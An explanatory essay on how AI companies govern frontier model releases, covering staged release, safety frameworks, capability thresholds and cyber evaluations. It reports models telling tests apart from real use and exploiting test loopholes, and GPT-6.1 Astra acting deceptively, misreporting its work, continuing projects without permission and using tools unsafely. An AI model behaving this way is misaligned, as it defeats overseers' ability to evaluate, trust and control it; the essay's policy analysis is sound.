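# Governance before release: what an AI company should have in place before it releases a powerful model

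## What happens between finishing a model and releasing it?

An AI company that has trained a powerful new model has to decide who may use it, how they can access it and on what terms. Governance before release is the set of rules, tests and approvals the company uses to make that decision. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model that can write software or explain biology for an ordinary customer may also help somebody break into a computer network or make a pathogen. For years companies made these decisions case by case. In 2023 some began writing rules in advance, and in 2025 some of those rules began to become legal requirements.

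### From a trained model to a public one

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data over weeks or months. This adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and alternates between training and testing until the model meets its specification. Engineers then combine the model with an interface, search tools and content filters to make a product.

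"Finished" is a loose word, because a model is in use well before its release. The company tests it and trains it further, and staff may also use it for the company's own projects. All of this is internal use, meaning any use of the model inside the company that built it. Outsiders see little of this stage, and Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know especially little about systems that companies run only for themselves.

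Before giving outsiders access, the company tests what the model can do. Its staff run standard sets of questions and practical tasks, and red teams try to provoke harmful behaviour. Finding no problems is weak evidence that the model is safe. Red teams with little time or access miss flaws, and according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

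How the company responds to the results depends on its frontier safety framework, if it has one. This is a set of written rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. In it, the company usually promises to take certain steps if the tests show that a model has a certain ability.

The "if" in such a promise is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of Anthropic's thresholds at that time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

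A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, put filters around it, watch accounts for misuse and protect the weights against theft. They use several safeguards at once because each can fail. Attackers who try to get around current models' safeguards still often succeed.

Frameworks commonly call for one evaluation before safeguards are added and another afterwards. The first shows what a malicious user could do with the unprotected model. The second assesses residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A company may present this second assessment as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a stated use is acceptably safe. Companies differ in who then decides whether to release the model. NVIDIA's framework, for example, gives each model a risk score. At the second-highest score,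 the head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at the highest, an independent committee must approve it.

With the release, the company usually publishes a system card, a report that gives the model's test results and safeguards. This is often the main document outsiders can use to judge the decision to release, though they read it only after the company has decided. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that companies have adopted such documents unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

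### The range of release conditions

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose weights, data and code anyone can download. In practice, a company with a new frontier model has five release conditions to choose from.

| Who may use the model | What the company can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
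|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Use on its own systems | Everything | All access, unless the weights have leaked |
| Named partners | Use through its interface; for a partner with a copy, only what the partner reports | The model behind the interface, but not a partner's copy | Interface access at once; a copy only by enforcing the contract |
| Vetted customers | Accounts and requests, but not every shared login | The model, its filters and its usage limits | Any account, or the whole service |
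| Any paying or registered customer (general availability) | The same, over far more accounts | The same | The same, but not answers that users have saved |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Almost nothing | Later versions, which users may ignore | Its own download page, but no existing copy |

These rows reflect two separate choices: how many people get access, and whether they receive the model's answers or the model itself. The second choice largely determines what the company can take back.

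When OpenAI shared GPT-2, an early language model, with outside researchers in 2019, some partners received the model under contract and others used it through a secure interface. The contract, summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), allowed partners to use the model only for approved research and barred them from passing it on. Partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. These are real controls, but they depend on each partner's honesty and security. The report acknowledges that each additional partner raises the chance of a leak.

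Vetted customers normally use the model over the internet, while it runs on the company's servers. The company can check who they are before giving them access, log their requests, limit how quickly they make them and close their accounts. Solaiman points out that the company cannot detect every customer who shares a password or a screen with someone it hasn't vetted. This is a form of restricted release, in which a company releases a model only to selected users or withholds some capabilities from most users. A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general availability in 2026.

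The technical controls stay the same at general availability. If testers find a new way around the filters, the company can fix the fault for every user at once. However, developers can train a second model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and shutting down the stronger model's service does not affect the second model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

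A developer has less control over a model once its weights are published. Users can download the weights and run the model on their own computers or rented ones. Their requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't log them, filter them or close a user's account. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again.

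In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model. A user of Hugging Face, the largest model-hosting site, then posted a copy of one version with a note that Microsoft had taken the original down.

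Companies have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can study the model closely, firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people who can't afford to train a large model can adapt one to a neglected language. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control. But a company that misjudges the danger cannot correct the mistake after the weights are out. A leak has the same effect as a decision to publish. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

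### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The idea that a company might hold back a language model for safety reasons became widely known with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It was very weak by the standards of 2026, but it could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, although users often needed a few tries to get a good one.

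OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including misleading news articles, impersonations and phishing messages. The company published a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but said the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

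In May OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" for what it was doing: it would publish a family of models gradually and study the effects after each step. GPT-2 existed in four sizes, which developers count in parameters, roughly the number of weights. The company published the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its first posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.)

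In the meantime, four research institutions worked with OpenAI on the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models, and the scores out of 10 were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that they could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four different ideologies by training it further on extremist material. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

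In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full GPT-2 model. It had watched public forums and found some talk of spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code. The lack of evidence could mean that GPT-2 was harmless, that the delay helped, or that capable groups used the model where OpenAI could not look. The company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. It was also not the only possible source of such a model, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Because each stage put weights on the internet, OpenAI could have responded to bad news after the August release by cancelling the November one, but it could not have taken back the August model.

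OpenAI also had no rule for moving from one stage to the next. In its May update, it listed the factors it weighed, including ease of use, the likelihood that others would replicate the model, and the demand for beneficial uses, but it did not say what finding would have stopped the release. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that it had been difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and that developers urgently needed principled frameworks for such decisions.

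### From company frameworks to law

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first company published one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development.

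Governments encouraged the practice before they required it. On 21 May 2024, the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen AI developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for their most capable models and to manage risks throughout development and deployment. Four more developers joined later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed these voluntary commitments but said, in remarks quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

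At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute that access.

Legal requirements came next. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which makes their promises binding, although the companies still draft them. In the European Union, a Code of Practice helps companies meet their duties under the AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025, with full enforcement due in mid-2026.

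### What a release decision has to answer

With or without a framework, the people who decide on a release have to answer three questions: what the model can do as it comes out of training, what it can do with its safeguards in place, and who will be able to use it. They have to answer the first two from tests that can miss things. The third depends as much on how the company releases the model as on whom it chooses to give access, because it can usually correct a mistake while it hosts the model but not after it has published the weights.

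The remaining question is who should have the authority to approve a release. In 2019, OpenAI made that decision itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, partly because auditors who depend on the developer for access might fear losing it if they shared unflattering results. Companies have since set up their own approval procedures, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found no established way to check before release whether a developer is right that the risk is acceptable.

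## Why should the rules be written before the model is ready?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages without deciding beforehand what finding would stop the release. A reasonable defence of this approach is that a company knows far more about a model after testing it, so it might as well wait for the results before writing the rules. The argument for writing them earlier has four premises.

1. A finished model brings commercial pressure to release it.
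2. Tests and safeguards take months to build, so a company that starts late must either hold up the release or go ahead without them.
3. A company cannot undo some releases.
4. Outsiders can check a decision only against a rule that predates it.

If these hold, a company should decide which findings would delay a release, and what it would then have to do, before it has a model to sell.

### How well the premises hold up

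Companies feel pressure to release. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic has since acquired public shareholders. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day, before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

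It is less clear how much the pressure changes decisions. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced, eleven days after the listing, that it had paused some releases and postponed training its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may accept a delay that customers won't. Still, it is safer to claim that the pressure tempts companies than to predict that they will give in.

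The claim about time has better support. In October 2024 Anthropic described ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of safeguards that its teams were still building under its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The safeguards included classifiers, which are models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic put ASL-3 into force seven months later, in May 2025. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding holes in its classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. It met that goal in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

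By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. Amodei disclosed the pause in an essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also raised the standards it wants to meet before it trains its next model. It therefore moved the start of pre-training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

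Once a company publishes a model's weights, as with WizardLM 2, it cannot undo the release, and that alone is almost enough reason to write the rules in advance. A company can shut down a hosted model, but this only partly undoes the release, because an attacker who has already used the model to find a software flaw will still know about the flaw. For hosted models, the argument for advance rules therefore depends more on the other premises.

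Anybody can criticise a release on its merits, but outsiders can show that a company departed from its own standard only if the company set that standard beforehand. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These were small lapses, but nobody could have called the evaluations late without a written deadline.

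A more serious dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model that triggered the company's own "High" designation for cybersecurity. Some critics argued that OpenAI released it without certain safeguards that the designation required. *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats this as an allegation and suggests that the wording of such frameworks may be loose enough to allow such a release. The critics could make this argument only because OpenAI had published a framework, but publication doesn't guarantee that anyone can settle it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often rely on private internal tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

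Anthropic (2026) gave another reason when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. It had wanted the original to work as an "internal forcing function" that would lead staff to build certain safeguards sooner, because they could not launch a model without them. Anthropic credits the policy with its increasingly accurate classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. That is the company's judgement of its own policy, but the classifiers exist and other companies have since built similar ones.

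### Risks that nobody foresees and thresholds that turn out wrong

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. Critics of writing rules in advance can fairly ask how anyone in 2023 could have written sensible ones for the later models.

The usual reply is that a company can make its commitments conditional on capability thresholds. To set a threshold, it has to guess which capabilities would be dangerous, but not when they will appear or which model will have them. It can also define the near levels in detail and only sketch the distant ones, as Anthropic did when it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank.

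Gaps in the rules are harmless only if the company fills them before the rules are needed. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, and the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model that reached Critical. In September 2026, 17 months after the revision, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A company can at least settle questions that don't require foresight, such as who decides, who must see the test results and what happens when a test finds a danger that is not on the list.

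A good deal of evidence, much of it from Anthropic, supports the worry that early thresholds will be wrong. The company found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

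Other thresholds had flawed wording. One in version 3.0 concerned AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the former in version 3.1. Anthropic conceded a worse fault in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview: on a very literal reading, this model and many others already met the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, because they make the relevant people more productive in general. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold as intended and said it would probably revise the text, which it did in May 2026.

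None of this shows that a company would do better without a threshold. When it is unsure whether a model has met the threshold, it can apply the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic says it has done, and accept that some will prove unnecessary. It can also correct the text in public, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most new versions. In the May revision, however, Anthropic changed the wording after a model had arguably met the threshold as written. Anthropic's interpretation was the natural one, but a company with worse motives could do the same.

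### When a company rewrites its own rules

The largest revision so far of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the 2023 text, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

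Version 3.0 removed that commitment to pause. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and one of measures it believes the whole industry should take. It publishes nonbinding safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. The company said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

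Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were ambiguous and made a weak public case. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And Anthropic could not meet the policy's highest levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the upper levels so that it could comply easily, but rejected this as against the spirit of the policy. It preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached that point.

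thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a pair of newsletter posts, described the result as giving up on hard commitments and on barriers to release. The second of thezvi's posts argued that since Anthropic can change the contents at any time, the policy depends on trust, and that readers should treat it as a plan of action.

For voluntary rules, this objection is largely right. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months and ended before the company reached the levels at which keeping it would have been most expensive. But a company can abandon an unwritten practice without anybody noticing. Because this rule was written, critics could compare the old text with the new and identify what had been removed.

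A company can drop a rule at will unless someone outside the company controls it. Amodei has come to share this view. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He presented Anthropic's latest voluntary measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

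### Restraint and rivals

The most awkward objection to advance commitments, and the one behind the change to Anthropic's policy, is that if a careful company holds its model back and a careless one does not, customers move to the careless one and the world may be no safer. Amodei also called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

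OpenAI wrote a provision for this situation into its framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon after it appeared.

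This handles competition better than dropping the rule would. OpenAI still normally does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The exception has stated conditions, and nobody can use it secretly without breaking the framework. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. If every company reserved the right to be only slightly more careful than its least careful rival, standards could still fall a long way. Anterola and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which companies come under pressure to match a rival that adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers. They propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them, and any company could set stricter ones.

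Anthropic used to answer the objection by arguing that good practice spreads. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the same principles informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei calls this a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also pushes other companies to build powerful systems faster, and that its safety practices are too weak to justify this. Both effects can be real, and there is no good estimate of their relative size.

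OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, as a system that could do harder tasks with less supervision. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued projects without asking permission and tried to use external tools when that was unsafe. According to Mint, the model had also become less "lazy" when a task got difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

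OpenAI held back a nearly finished product the day before its annual developer conference, despite strong rivals in the market. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Restraint was easier than usual because OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and because an assistant that lies about its work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved but criminals could misuse.

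The episode also shows why outsiders need to know the rule. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on describing its work to users. She said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the report that carried her remarks did not name them. OpenAI may have set the bar long before the tests, or its staff may have decided the results were bad only after seeing them. Without knowing which, nobody outside the company can tell whether the next model has met the same bar.

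### Claude Mythos Preview

A company would be strongly tempted to release a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it from general availability in April 2026, even though the company's framework did not require it to.

According to the system card, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff began using it on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both attackers and defenders could use this ability. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, and restricted its use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic notes in a footnote that this decision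 "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The policy did apply to the model in other ways. Because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how it changed the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from the dangers covered by the policy remained low. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that this risk would stay low for novel chemical and biological weapons even after a general release. But the policy had no separate threshold for hacking ability. Anterola and colleagues trace this gap through two versions of the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic warned that a model able to automate sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards for later. In version 3.0, it dropped the category without settling either. Version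 3.0 took effect on the day staff began using Mythos Preview, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

On a favourable reading, Anthropic's staff used good judgement where the policy had no rule. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a dangerous hacking tool may not be severe enough to count. No list of thresholds will be complete, so a company also needs people who will act on a danger that is not listed. Anthropic's staff tested for hacking ability although no threshold required it, took the results seriously and gave up the revenue from a general release. Version 3.1 of the policy, issued five days before the system card, had confirmed that the company could take such measures whenever it saw fit.

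On an unfavourable reading, the policy failed to govern the kind of case it was written for. Anthropic describes it as an attempt to deal with risks that are absent when it is written but could emerge rapidly. Such a risk emerged, and the policy had no bearing on the most important release decision the company had yet made. It also gave no condition under which Anthropic could later release the model to everyone. ARI calls the decision responsible but voluntary, and notes that little would compel the next developer with such a model to do the same.

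These readings are compatible, since one is about the decision and the other about the framework. The case shows that a company can hold back without an advance rule. It is weak evidence that judgement is enough, because it is one decision by one company that had unusually clear test results. The system card also gives grounds for caution, because Anthropic admits that late in its evaluations it discovered oversights which had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

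The case also bears on the objection about foresight, because Anthropic did foresee this danger. Version 2.2 named it in May 2025, including the discovery of new zero-day flaws, but nine months later the company had still not decided what level of ability should count or what it would do when a model reached that level.

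## Which capabilities should trigger the rules, and how are they measured?

The hard part of writing a threshold is deciding how much ability should count, which Anthropic never did for hacking. Companies mostly agree on which dangers to list. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, which could speed up AI development and so bring the other dangers sooner. Companies agree much less on when a model becomes dangerous and how to tell.

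Hacking is the easiest of these dangers to study because testers can simulate an entire attack and count how often a model succeeds, which nobody can do for a biological attack.

### From a harm scenario to a required response

A company begins with a harm scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques they use, the stages of the attack and how much damage it does. One such scenario is a criminal gang that breaks into a company's network, moves from machine to machine and takes control of the whole system.

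The company then looks for the ability that would make this scenario more likely. For example, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how Google DeepMind studied several high-impact cyberattacks, asked experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how much advances in AI could reduce that cost.

The stage most likely to fail matters most, because an attack usually fails if any stage does. Suppose an attack has three stages with success rates of 80%, 50% and 2%, so that the attacker succeeds 0.8% of the time. A model that makes the first two stages certain raises this only to 2%, while a model that raises the last stage from 2% to 20% raises it to 8%. Anterola and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Models already help a great deal with planning, but an attacker must also obtain materials, stabilise the agent and spread it, which takes physical work and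 practised skill. They warn that laboratory automation is lowering these barriers, and that an attacker who can choose between several routes is less constrained than a single chain of stages suggests.

Testers can't let a model attack real companies to measure how well it can do so, so they need a substitute test. A useful test has to be hard enough that the best models don't already get nearly everything right. Other groups should be able to reproduce its results, and it should resemble the harm in question. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets these conditions and also covers the whole path to an attack.

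Next, the company picks a trigger value, the result at which it will act. Anthropic has run trials that compare how well experts plan biological work with and without its models. It set the signal in advance at a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Claude Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold improvement. The samples were small and the published figures had no margins of error, so 1.97 is hardly different from 2.

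The last element is the required response, such as stronger filters, better protection of the weights or a halt. Because these take time, a company may set an earlier warning threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may instead change the alert threshold.

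### How three companies define dangerous hacking ability

The wording below comes from OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). OpenAI repeated its definition of Critical in September 2026.

| Company and level | What the model can do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations | Secures the model during development and sufficiently reduces the risk before release |
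| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | Also reduces the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Assesses residual risk and writes a safety case before external release; recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
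| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No response fixed in advance |

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among its member companies on the core cyber thresholds, but the companies' published wording shows less agreement. OpenAI defines its levels by what the model can do, while Google defines its threshold by how much damage would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold, for example if it automated attacks that defenders could easily stop.

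Both approaches leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened" or say how many systems count as "many", and Google doesn't put a number on "severe". Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, so a rival's release of a similar model should not stop Google's own model from reaching the level. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

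The newest versions still have these gaps. In version 3.1, Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers models that evade human control and weapons, but not cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research.

This difference had visible results in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, so it added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anterola and colleagues judge that Claude Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic restricted that model by a separate decision.

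### Expected harm as a common scale

To compare thresholds with such different wording, Anterola and colleagues propose translating them into expected harm, the average damage per year that a model would add. For each kind of attack they calculate:

*added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)*

They then add up the results for all kinds of attack. To use invented figures, if criminals attempt some fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. A model can therefore be dangerous by making attacks more effective or by letting more people attempt them.

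The total also depends on who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues scale it by the release conditions. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm per year to the roughly $500 billion from cybercrime without AI. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53.

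They are right to present these figures as an illustration, because most of the inputs are their own estimates. The $500 billion baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures also leave out any benefit to defenders, although the same model can help find and fix flaws. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, where defensive AI is probably most useful. If defenders prevented three quarters of that harm, the total added harm would fall to about $31 billion.

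Even then it would be far above $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues regard this as their firmest result. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of their baseline, so almost any tool that made criminals slightly more productive would cross it. The California figure also refers to a single incident, whereas theirs adds up many small frauds over a year. The formula is more useful for showing what a company would need to measure than for deciding whether it may release a model.

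### The 32-step network attack

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold on a test used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, rather than on these dollar figures. In the test, an AI agent has to take over a simulated corporate network, which requires 32 steps. Every model starts with the same way into the network, so the test doesn't measure how well a model could find its own way in.

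Anterola and colleagues collected the results below. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), except for GPT-4o, whose average comes from runs of 10 million. The last column gives the two-sided 95% exact interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the count.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions | Compatible success rates |
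|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The count for Mythos Preview changed after its release. AISI first reported 3 completions in 10 runs, and a later evaluation found 6. Both counts are compatible with a true rate of 45%, so chance alone could explain the difference.

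Luck could also explain much of the gap in successes between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two models completed the same number of steps on average. If two equally good models had eight successes between them in 20 runs, they would differ by at least this much about one time in six. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview substantially exceeds GPT-5.5 on this test. That may well be true, but ten runs each are too few to establish it.

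A score of zero is even easier to misread. A model that succeeds 31% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 40, so ten failures do not rule out that success rate at the usual 95% standard. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for several models with no completions. Testers would need 72 runs without a success to support that figure at the same standard.

The proposed minimum trigger is the first full completion of the attack. A company would have to apply stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero, with the number of runs, the token budget and the test software fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues reason that no model completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change. A company could also dispute a trigger value of, say, 5% more easily than the difference between no completions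 and one.

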